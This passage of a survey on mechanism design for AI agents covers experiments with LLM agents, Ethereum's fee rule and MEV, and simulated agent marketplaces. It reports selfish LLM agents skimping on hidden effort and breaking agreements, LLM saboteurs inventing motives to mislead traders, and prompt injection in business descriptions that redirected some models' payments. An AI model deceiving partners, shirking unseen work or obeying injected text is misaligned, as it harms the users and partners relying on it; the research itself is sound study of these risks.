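where W\*(ω) is the highest total payoff possible in state ω, W(M, ω) is the total in the best equilibrium under M, and E is the average over states. The theorem is that this gap is above zero for every mechanism the designer could use.

The proof by Huang and colleagues assumes that, under every available mechanism, there is at least one state in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. In such a state, even the best equilibrium falls short of the best outcome. An equilibrium in any other state can at most match the best outcome, so the average shortfall is positive. It is at least the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest possible positive shortfall. The software example has one state and a smallest shortfall of 1, so this bound is 1, which equals the firms' loss in their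 better equilibrium.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on this assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in social dilemmas if defecting leaves the same evidence as the best outcome, because any payments then cancel out, as they did with testing. It also holds if agents can gain more by defecting than the designer can take away from them. They accept that it fails when a contract can cover everything, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. One version of the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* limits the claim to "realistic" mechanisms, and another limits it to "common" ones.

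Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the idea of incomplete contracts in 1999. They argued that people who can't describe future events may still be able to forecast what they will gain or lose. The parties could agree to report their payoffs after an event happens, under rules that turn those reports into a decision. This works only if they can commit not to renegotiate, and other economists doubted that people could. Software may make that commitment easier to keep, since the parties can hand their agreement to a program that neither can change. But the reports help only with events that both parties see, so they can't settle whether an agent tested its work if only that agent knows.

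### Agents told to care about the group

The proposed remedy is to change agents' objectives. A prosocial agent in this model maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. In the software example, if its partner tests, testing is worth 16 + 32λ to the agent and skimping is worth 18 + 31λ. Testing is the better choice once λ exceeds 2, which means the agent values its partner's profit more than two thirds as highly as its own.

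Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium if any agent's departure from it would reduce the total. The agents must also be able to tell which outcome is best, which requires information that the mechanism lacks. An agent with good intentions still can't identify the best outcome if it doesn't know whether a job needs speed or care.

To test the idea, they ran 27,000 single-round games with five language models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. The games were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, half of them with hidden effort. In one scenario, two companies that sell access to AI models decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud and how much unseen work to put into them. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, others had instructions to maximise the group's, and a third set apparently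 had neither.

In two of the three contract conditions, the agents could negotiate an agreement, but it could not mention effort. They knew in advance whether the agreement would be enforced. If it was, a program could impose fines, transfer points or override a player's visible choice. The table shows the percentage of games with hidden effort that ended in the best joint outcome, averaged over the five models.

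| Game and contract | Own payoff | Neither instruction | Group payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Hidden effort clearly made enforced contracts less effective for selfish agents. They visibly cooperated 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98% in the stag hunt, but often skimped on effort. When there was no effort to hide, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents shrank to 16 percentage points in both games, a difference that could be due to chance.

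However, the percentages overstate the damage, because an outcome worth 31 out of 32 points counts as a failure. In the stag hunt, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 87% as many points as prosocial agents without contracts, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they earned 63% as many.

The near-perfect scores in the last column mainly show that the models followed instructions, since an agent told to make the group's total its goal no longer faces a dilemma. They don't show that a developer could train such a disposition into a model, or that the disposition would last if a partner exploited the model.

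Agents given neither instruction rarely reached the best outcome without a contract, but with one they did so in 82% to 94% of games, even when nobody would enforce it. They behaved as though an agreement to cooperate included an unwritten promise to do the work properly. One published prompt told the players to honour their commitment, so they may simply have been obeying it. Even so, telling an agent to keep its word is a much smaller intervention than making it maximise everyone's welfare. The result weakens Huang and colleagues' conclusion that agents must be "intrinsically prosocial".

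It also suggests that a single λ doesn't describe a model very well. Huang and colleagues used games without contracts or hidden effort to estimate λ, and found it was at or near zero for four of the five models. But the same four models usually put in the hidden effort once they had made an agreement.

In a second experiment, contracts failed for a different reason. Five agents shared a lake that held at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever they left doubled each month. If each agent took 10 tons a month, the lake refilled completely, and the group could catch 600 tons in a year. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons, averaged over all the contract conditions, while unenforced agreements raised it by about 30 tons.

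Enforced contracts lowered the catch by about 28 tons, although the ideal rule of 10 tons each was easy to write. The agents set limits that were far too strict and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was wasteful. Better drafting could fix this problem, but the theorem concerns losses that remain even when the drafting is perfect.

### A marketplace of self-interested traders

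*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites the theorem as part of the motivation for a larger simulation. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. The agents bartered with their neighbours for 200 rounds, and an agent could cheat by taking its partner's goods without handing over its own. After round 50, Ng and Shen added 4 traders programmed to always cheat. They added 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150.

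The agents could talk to one another in all eight conditions, and seven of the conditions added something else. The table shows how much utility the average honest agent accumulated in each condition.

| Condition | What it added | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program that completes trades delegated to it | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | The freedom to drop partners and seek new ones | 1,352 |
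| Governance | A regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Binding contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | A public trust score | 1,105 |
| Judicial | Complaints for a fee, decided from the public record | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | The power to spend 1 point to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

These results neither support nor undermine the theorem. Every honest agent's prompt described it as self-interested, and Ng and Shen leave prosocial agents to future work. They also didn't calculate the best possible total, so the gap between it and the actual total is unknown. The program recorded every delivery and every theft, so a contract could have covered all the conduct that mattered.

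Contracts did poorly here mainly because the agents avoided them. Agents completed 2,717 trades when they could use contracts and 12,563 when they could only talk. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, 1,448 were rejected or expired, and agents broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. Contracts did well in Tewolde and colleagues' short games, but that success may not carry over to settings where traders can deal directly, since a procedure with several steps may put them off.

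The ranking is uncertain because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. When they replaced the programmed cheats in the mediation condition with language models told to sabotage the market, honest agents' utility rose by 14% under the crudest version of the saboteurs' prompt. They suggest that these saboteurs gave the other agents more opportunities to trade, but the rise could equally be due to chance. The difference between contracting and communication alone is only 7%, so it could be due to chance too.

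The most damaging saboteurs lowered utility by 13%. They cited genuine trades from the public record and invented motives for them, such as a partner saving its best prices for somebody else. Honest agents could check the trades but not the motives. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with one another than when the saboteurs were simple programs.

### Nearly aligned agents and the worst outcome

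Like rules alone, good intentions can't guarantee the best outcome, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the weaker part, and its quality is all that humanity cares about. The agents care about it too, but the one that chooses the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they choose the same. The table shows one corner of the game, with the row agent's payoff first.

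| | Partner chooses 7 | Partner chooses 6 | Partner chooses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses 7 | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 |
| Agent chooses 6 | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| Agent chooses 5 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |
| Agent chooses 4 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |

This is a larger version of the Traveler's Dilemma from the previous section, so an agent gains by going one level below the other whenever the other is above 0. For example, the best reply to 7 is 6, which earns 10 instead of 9, because going one lower reduces quality by one point and raises the bonus by 2. At 0 neither agent can go lower, and an agent that raised its quality alone would lose its bonus without improving the service. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives the worst possible service and earns each agent 2 instead of 9. Adding quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the range of quality,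 but the equilibrium stays at 0.

Prosocial agents would do better, but only if they also coordinated. The two payoffs always add up to twice the quality plus 4, so undercutting by one level lowers their total by 2, although the agent who undercuts gains 1 point. An agent with λ above one half won't undercut, so quality 7 becomes an equilibrium. Every lower quality that both agents might choose also becomes an equilibrium, and 0 remains one however large λ is.

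If quality is verifiable, a contract works better. Suppose the agent with the lower quality has to pay the other 3. If its partner chooses 5, an agent now earns 5 by choosing 4, 7 by choosing 5, and 8 by going higher. Going higher than the partner is better at every level below 7, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 7. Even agents with good dispositions need rules that lead them to a good equilibrium, and where nobody can verify what an agent did, rules don't suffice without good dispositions.

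*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical failure among restaurant-booking agents. Each makes phantom reservations to secure seats for its own users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though every agent has done what its designers wanted. Huang also contributed to a workshop presentation by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, which includes the line "Aligned individuals are not enough; group-level design is needed."

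### What could fill the gaps

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared the goals that designers give AI systems to incomplete contracts between people. Suppose a worker and a robot are carrying boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in the way. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase, knowing that the job doesn't include breaking things. The robot has only its stated goal. Human contracts can be short because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI systems that could work out those terms.

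Language models have read a great deal about human norms, and the agents that put in unseen effort after a vague agreement seemed to follow one of them. But knowing a norm doesn't guarantee keeping it, and agents running on the same models skimped on effort when told to maximise their own payoff. In a small test with Grok, Huang and colleagues kept an agreement to cooperate the same and changed only whether the agents expected it to be enforced. Agents broke the agreement 4% of the time when they expected enforcement and 27% of the time when they didn't.

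Courts and norms also fill different gaps. A judge can decide what a contract requires in a case nobody foresaw, but can't punish carelessness nobody can prove. A norm can discourage such carelessness without proof, provided the agent has really adopted it.

AI agents have no obvious equivalent of the judge. The governance graph that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built can punish only the patterns its designers listed, so it is itself an incomplete contract. Huang and colleagues point to the Ricardian contract, which Ian Grigg described in a 2004 paper. The parties sign an agreement in ordinary language, code carries out as much of it as possible, and a court settles disputes from the text. The code handles routine cases quickly, but the agents still depend on a human court for the rest.

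Relying on norms requires someone to give agents good dispositions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* observes that prosocial prompting or training can help when providers and users choose to deploy it. However, they may not want to. Suppose each firm in the software example chooses between a prosocial agent, which always tests, and a selfish one. Two prosocial agents earn 16 each. A selfish agent paired with a prosocial one earns 18 and leaves its partner with 13. Two selfish agents that choose at random, as in the equilibrium above, earn 14 each on average. Choosing the selfish agent is therefore a dominant strategy, and the firms are again in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

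A firm could escape this dilemma if it could verify the other agent's disposition before dealing with it. A contract could then require a prosocial agent, even though it couldn't require testing. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect one another's code. An instruction in a prompt would be fairly easy to check, but a disposition learned in training would be much harder to confirm. Designers will often not know an agent's disposition, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) extend mechanism design to agents whose preferences and capabilities are unknown.

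## Ethereum's transaction fee: an auction rule written into software

Defenders of mechanism design answer the clean-slate objection by pointing to settings where participants can act only through a program. Ethereum, a public blockchain, is one of the best examples. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain jointly, and Ethereum's computers also run programs, such as currency exchanges and lending services. People use the network by sending transactions, which are instructions to move money or run one of these programs. In August 2021, a new pricing rule replaced the auction that decided which transactions Ethereum processed. A game theorist had analysed the new rule in detail beforehand.

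Many of the participants are trading bots. These software agents mostly aren't AI models. They follow strategies that programmers wrote, as the delivery agents in *Rules of Encounter* did, so the case provides little evidence about how LLM agents would play. It provides more evidence about whether rules hold once they run as code, which also matters to people who want to build markets for AI agents on similar infrastructure.

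### From an auction to a posted price

Ethereum processes transactions in batches called blocks, one about every 13 seconds in 2021 and every 12 seconds now. For each block, a single block producer chooses which waiting transactions to include and in what order. Until September 2022, the producers were miners, who competed for each block by solving computational puzzles. Since then they have been validators, who deposit ether, the network's currency, and are chosen at random to produce blocks.

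Each block has limited room, measured in units of computation called gas. A simple transfer uses 21,000 gas. Users pay for each unit in gwei, or billionths of an ether.

Under the old rules, users bid a price per unit of gas, producers took the highest bids, and everyone paid what they had bid. As in any first-price auction, the best bid depended on the other bids. Wallets, the programs people use to send transactions, tried to estimate the best bid, but users often overpaid.

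A second-price auction would be no better, because the producer runs the auction and can send fake transactions. Roughgarden (2020) gives an example in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*. A block has room for three transactions, the bids are 10, 8 and 3, and everyone pays the lowest bid included. An honest producer collects 9. A producer that replaces the lowest bid with a fake bid of 8 collects 16 from the other two users.

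Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP-1559*, proposed a rule that takes the price out of the producer's hands. (EIP stands for Ethereum Improvement Proposal.) Every transaction in a block has to pay the same base fee per unit of gas, which the software calculates from the previous block:

next base fee = base fee × (1 + (1/8) × (gas used − target) / target)

The target is half of a block's maximum size. The table shows what happens to a base fee of 20 gwei.

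| Gas used by the block | Next base fee, in gwei |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 |
| Half the target | 18.75 |
| The target | 20 |
| One and a half times the target | 21.25 |
| Twice the target (a full block) | 22.5 |

Six full blocks in a row double the base fee. The software destroys, or "burns", the base fee instead of paying it to the block's producer. This makes the remaining ether slightly more valuable, so the burn works like a refund to everyone who holds ether.

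Users can add a tip for the producer, and they set a cap on the total price. With a base fee of 20, a tip of 2 and a cap of 60, a user pays 22. The protocol burns 20 and the producer gets 2. If the base fee rises to 59, the user pays 60 and the producer gets 1. If the base fee is above 60, the transaction waits.

### When honest bidding is safe

Roughgarden advises users to set the cap at what the transaction is worth to them and the tip at what it costs the producer to include it. Suppose that cost is 1 gwei per unit of gas, the base fee is 20, and the block has room for everyone willing to pay 21. Users then don't have to guess what others will bid. A user who values inclusion at 30 pays 21 and gains 9. A higher tip would only raise the price, and a lower one would keep the transaction out. A user who values inclusion at 15 stays out, and would lose 6 by getting in.

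This is slightly weaker than a dominant strategy, because other users could overstate their caps and fill the block. But it is simple enough for a wallet to follow automatically, much like the published strategies that Zlotkin and Rosenschein had in mind.

The advice fails when demand jumps so fast that more users are willing to pay the base fee than a block can hold. In one of Roughgarden's examples, demand more than doubles when the base fee is 33. The fee takes five full blocks, or just over a minute, to climb to 60, when a block can again hold everyone willing to pay it. Until then, users compete through their tips, which makes the rule a first-price auction again.

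Producers have no reason to cheat if they care only about the fees from the current block. They earn a tip for each real transaction they include, but for a fake one they would have to pay the base fee themselves, and that fee is burned. A cartel of producers could still publish empty blocks to push the base fee down and then collect larger tips. Buterin and colleagues argue that such a cartel would be unstable, because a member who kept publishing ordinary blocks would earn more than the rest, and nobody could prove which member had done it.

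The burn also protects the rule from side deals. Suppose the base fee were 20 and went to the producer. A user who values a transaction at 12 could pay the 20 and privately get 10 back, leaving the user with a gain of 2 and the producer with 10. The base fee would then have no effect. Because the software burns the fee, the user and producer would together have to give up 20 to process a transaction worth 12, and no private arrangement can make that worthwhile.

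Because past blocks set the amount burned, users and the producer of the current block cannot lower it through a private deal. If the software instead burned half of every bid in a first-price auction, a user who would have bid 100 could bid zero and privately pay the producer 75. The producer would get 75 instead of 50, and the user would save 25. Roughgarden proved that under EIP-1559 no agreement between a producer and users can make them better off together than they could be through ordinary bids. The designer considered private deals outside the auction and wrote a rule that guards against them.

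The defence has limits. Suppose a block has one place left, the base fee is 20, and two users value the place at 30 and 26. Under EIP-1559, each user must guess the other's tip. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021) describes an alternative rule that replaces the users' tips with a fixed one. If that tip is 1, both users can honestly offer 21, but the producer has no reason to prefer either of them, and the user who values the place at 30 can pay the producer privately to be chosen.

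Chung and Shi (2021) proved in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* that when space is limited, any rule that makes honest bidding a dominant strategy also lets some producer and user gain from a private deal, unless the rule processes no transactions. Even with unlimited space, a rule that makes honest bidding dominant and prevents profitable private deals must leave the producer with no revenue, according to *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design* (2022).

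Chung and Shi got around their result by assuming that a fake or inflated bid is risky because the sender may be unable to withdraw it and may have to pay in a later block. But their auction usually has to choose among eligible transactions at random, and it processes fewer of them as the risk shrinks. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) adds that proofs about side deals cover only a limited class of contracts. They leave out, for example, a participant who commits in advance to a strategy that depends on what others do.

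### Fees and waiting times after the change

The new rule took effect on 5 August 2021. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared roughly two weeks before the change with two weeks after it, using four computers around the world to record when each transaction was sent. The typical wait fell from 16.9 to 10.4 seconds, and the 75th-percentile wait fell from 34.0 to 18.6 seconds. Waits may have fallen because bidding became easier, because the maximum block size doubled and blocks could absorb short bursts of demand, or both.

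Users also bid much as Roughgarden had recommended, with low tips and caps usually well above the price they paid. Those who used the new bid format typically paid 45 gwei, compared with 54 for those who kept the old one, though this may be because early adopters were more skilled. Prices within a block at first became more spread out, with the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles rising from 26% to 34% of the median price. Liu and colleagues estimate that the gap would fall to 10% once everyone used the new format.

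About a fifth of blocks after the change were full. Users may have had to compete through tips in those blocks, so the exception in Roughgarden's theorem is not rare. Tips still stayed low, which suggests that few full blocks led to serious bidding wars.

Average fees hardly changed at first. Roughgarden had predicted this too, arguing that high fees came from a shortage of block space, which no pricing rule could fix. The later fall in fees fits his view. According to *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (2026), the median fee fell from $3.79 in early 2024 to about one cent in early 2026. The base fee formula stayed the same throughout, so something else must have caused the fall. One likely cause is that Ethereum increased its block space. The target has doubled from 15 to 30 million gas per block, according to *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026), and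 the maximum is now 60 million.

### Profits from the order of transactions

The fee rule governs what users pay for a place in a block, but the block's producer chooses the order of transactions, and that order can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a token trades at $100 everywhere until a large purchase on an exchange that runs on Ethereum pushes the price there to $103. Whoever trades next can buy the token elsewhere for $100 and sell it on that exchange for up to $103, and the producer decides who that is. The producer can also buy just before the large purchase and sell just after it, which makes that buyer pay a higher price.

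Researchers call such profits maximal extractable value, or MEV. They existed before EIP-1559, and Buterin and colleagues listed lower risks from MEV among the benefits of the burn. But Liu and colleagues found that MEV's share of producers' revenue, excluding the fixed block reward, rose from about 15% to about 30%. The amount of MEV dipped briefly and then returned to its earlier level, while the burn took away much of the producers' other income.

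MEV also undermines the theorems about the fee rule, which assume that producers care only about fees. Suppose inclusion costs 21 per unit of gas, and the producer can earn 15 by trading right after a certain user. The user is willing to pay 30 but has reason to offer only 7, because the producer can cover the other 14, for example through a rebate, and still gain 1.

Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers*, proved that this also holds for fee rules other than EIP-1559. If producers can profit from a block's contents, no rule that ever charges users a fee can make honest bidding a dominant strategy and also make it best for producers to build blocks as intended. A rule that never charges a fee can't ensure that the most valuable transactions are included. Bahrani and colleagues take these results as a reason to add other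 components around the fee rule, such as competition among producers.

Ethereum's participants had already built such a component outside the protocol. Most producers now buy their blocks ready-made through a program called MEV-Boost, which works as follows:

1. Searchers, most of them bots, look for profitable trades and send them to builders.
2. Builders combine these trades with ordinary transactions into complete blocks, and bid to have their block published.
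3. Relays, which are intermediaries that both sides have to trust, show the producer the highest bid and a summary of the block.
4. The producer signs the summary. Only then does the relay release the contents, so the producer can't copy the trades and keep the profit.

More than 90% of blocks came through MEV-Boost in late 2022, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to limit MEV. Crypto Valley Journal's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade* put the figure above 88% in June 2026.

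None of this lets anyone avoid the base fee, because the other computers on the network reject any block that doesn't charge it. This part of the design has therefore held against side deals, as its designers intended. But Roughgarden modelled a producer who picks the transactions with the highest tips. Transactions are now chosen in a second auction with its own intermediaries, which his theorems don't cover.

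### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that pools deposits so that outsiders can't easily link the people who deposit money to those who withdraw it. Nobody could switch the program off, but the relays, builders and producers who decide what goes into a block are people and firms, many of them subject to American law.

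The relay run by Flashbots, a leading MEV company, refused to pass on blocks with sanctioned transactions. Another company, bloXroute, ran three versions of its relay, one of which complied with the sanctions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that, at first, relays that promised to comply supplied more than 80% of the blocks that came from builders. All of these relays let some sanctioned transactions through, but far fewer than other relays did. The *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) reports, based on the monitoring site MEV Watch, that 79% of all Ethereum blocks complied at one stage.

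Shares this high delayed transactions more than they blocked them. If four out of five blocks leave a transaction out and producers take turns at random, it waits five blocks on average, or about a minute. It has a 1% chance of waiting more than 20 blocks, or four minutes. A transaction is blocked completely only if every producer leaves it out.

Use of Tornado Cash nevertheless collapsed after the sanctions. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked deposits, withdrawals, balances and new users from January 2020 to June 2025, and found that the pools for large sums emptied first. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but activity had not recovered three months later. One reason may be that a pool hides its users less well when few people use it. The study didn't measure how many operators still left out Tornado Cash transactions, so it doesn't show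 whether the filtering ended when the sanctions did.

The episode supports the context objection as well as the clean-slate objection. In Roughgarden's model, a producer includes any transaction whose tip covers the cost of including it, provided the block has room. An ordinary tip will not persuade a producer who fears prosecution. The model of Bahrani and colleagues can account for this fear, because it lets producers prefer one block to another for any reason, but good rules are impossible in that model.

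### Who had to agree

The designers of EIP-1559 could write the price formula, the burn and the new bid format mostly from scratch, but they had to accept much else as it was. Block producers kept their control over the order of transactions and some control over the supply of space, since each can raise or lower the maximum block size by up to about 0.1%. If they all raised it, they could double it in about 710 blocks, or less than two and a half hours. The old bid format also had to keep working because wallets still used it. Three months after the change, 40% to 60% of transactions used the new format, and adoption had jumped around the time MetaMask, a popular wallet, made it the default.

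No single party could impose the new rule. Buterin and colleagues published the proposal in April 2019, more than two years before it took effect. In 2020 it competed with a plan called the Escalator, under which a bid would rise the longer it waited. Everyone agreed that the old auction was inefficient, as the Ethereum Foundation (2020) reported on its blog, but not on what should replace it. The several independent teams that write Ethereum's software had to agree on the change and build it into their programs. The operators of the network's computers then had to install the new versions. These operators included miners, whose total revenue fell once the base fee was burned.

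The same process now governs an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which would bring the trade between builders and producers under the protocol's own rules. A builder would commit to a block, the producer would publish that commitment, the builder would then reveal the contents, and the protocol would handle the payment (Frances, 2026, *Ethereum News*). Producers and builders would have less need to trust relays, though some relays may survive. Producers could still choose among builders, who could still choose what to leave out of their blocks.

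In June 2026, Ethereum's developers were aiming to introduce the Glamsterdam upgrade by the end of September. By late November it was running on one public test network and was scheduled for a second on 15 December, but it had no date for Ethereum itself, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). The upgrade includes a higher charge for transactions that permanently add to the data every computer has to store, which had raised concerns about programs already running on the network. The software teams reached what The Block calls "rough consensus" to go ahead.

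A defence against censorship is further off. It would make it harder for builders to leave out valid transactions, and the developers have planned it as the main feature of the next upgrade, Hegotá. But at the same November meeting, a co-founder of the research group Ethlabs argued for dropping the feature so that developers could concentrate on protecting Ethereum from quantum computers. The teams disagreed and postponed the decision.

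## Marketplaces built for AI agents

Most traders on Ethereum are bots that follow a programmer's strategy, so studying them can't show how well the defenders' reply works for AI models. An LLM agent in a marketplace has to search, bargain and choose between offers, and other participants can mislead it. Researchers have built several small marketplaces for such agents and recorded what the agents did.

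### How far to seal the market off

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that people should design agent markets deliberately instead of letting them grow by accident. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade. They call such an economy permeable to the extent that events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

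If agents pay for everything directly from their users' bank accounts, the market is highly permeable, because a run of bad trades could empty an account while its owner sleeps. If agents instead trade credits that buy only computing time, a user can lose no more than their credits. A completely sealed market would be safer still but useless, because no trade in it could get a user anything outside it, such as a hotel room.

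Tomašev and colleagues have in mind the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people act to prevent one. No firm can do this alone, because permeability depends on what everyone does. If one marketplace limits how fast agents can turn credits into money, traders can move to another that doesn't.

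A market's permeability also determines how much outside incentives can affect trading within it. A designer can keep out bribes and side payments by sealing the market, but every connection that makes the market useful, such as an exchange for ordinary money, also gives traders a way to pay each other outside the rules.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user in the market the same number of credits, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources. If two agents want the same holiday flat, the one whose user cares less could give it up in exchange for credits, then spend them later on something that user wants more. Verifiable credentials would identify each agent, and a reputation system would discourage cheating. They did not test this proposal in an experiment, and the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested made poor use of reputation.

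### A simulated market for meals and repairs

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* where customers' agents deal with agents for Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order is worth twice the usual price of its items if it includes everything the customer wants, and nothing otherwise. If the items usually cost $20, a customer who pays $18 for a complete order gains $22, while one who wanted outdoor seating and pays $18 at a restaurant without it loses $18.

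The customer's agent sees only names and descriptions in its search results, so it has to ask businesses about prices and extras. The program allows five actions: searching, sending a text message, proposing an order, paying, and collecting messages. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total gain possible. Agents did worse when they searched for businesses themselves, but the leading companies' models still did better than a customer who finds the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and doesn't check the extras.

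Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them but got no better results.

The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, although it was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%) in the smallest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. They conclude that businesses could gain more by replying faster than by improving what they sell.

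That conclusion may be too strong. In a companion test of whether agents favour the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in the timing test were also alike, the customer lost nothing when the agent accepted the first one, and a sensible person might do the same. The losses with longer lists are better evidence that haste hurts customers, since a longer list makes it more likely that an unsuitable business replies first. But longer lists also gave the agents more text to process, and difficulty with that could also explain the losses.

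In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues had businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, some falsely warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful injections. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

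These tricks expose a gap in the defenders' reply that whoever writes the code decides which moves are possible. The code here allowed only five moves, and all the tricks worked within them because free text can contain a lie, a threat or a fake instruction. A sealed-bid auction that accepts only a number prevents this. The marketplace could likewise make businesses fill in a form with prices and a yes or no for each extra. But agents would then lose the open conversation that lets them ask about things no form lists, which Bansal and colleagues expect to be one of the main benefits of such markets.

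The advantage of speed is easier to remove. A marketplace could hold all offers until a fixed time and then show them together. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this rule, but a later experiment compared trading formats, including one that collects all prices before anyone trades.

### The same traders under five sets of rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the traders and their preferences the same and changed only how they traded. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply one each at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, with a total gain of (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120. Agents knew their own value or cost and the results of earlier periods. The five formats were:

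- A call market, in which everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- A continuous double auction, in which agents arrive in random order and each can accept an existing offer, post a new one or pass.
- Posted offers, in which sellers name prices and buyers choose one or pass.
- Posted bids, in which buyers name prices and sellers choose one or pass.
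- Bilateral bargaining, in which buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, each names one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that traders achieved. Each model played ten markets of five periods in each format.

| Format | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
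| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The rules cause part of the loss, because bilateral bargaining may match the buyer with a value of 100 to the seller with a cost of 85, which leaves little to gain from a trade. Each buyer meets each seller a quarter of the time, and the gains from all the worthwhile pairs add up to 405. Even if everyone named their true value or cost, the average total would therefore be about 101, or 84% of the maximum. Gemini came close to that with 81%, but the other models fell far below it, so they must have missed many trades by bidding too low or asking too much.

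The continuous double auction failed in a different way. It averaged 2.42 trades per period, almost as many as the call market's 2.55, but captured much less of the possible gain. Two trades between the right traders would secure 115 of the 120 points, so some trades must have involved the wrong traders, such as the buyer who valued the item at only 50.

The format also affected how the gain was split. Buyers received 83.7% of it with posted offers and 14.3% with posted bids. In both formats, the side that named the prices got the smaller share, apparently because it made generous offers to be sure of a trade. A marketplace owner who chooses which side names the price may therefore also determine which side gets most of the gain.

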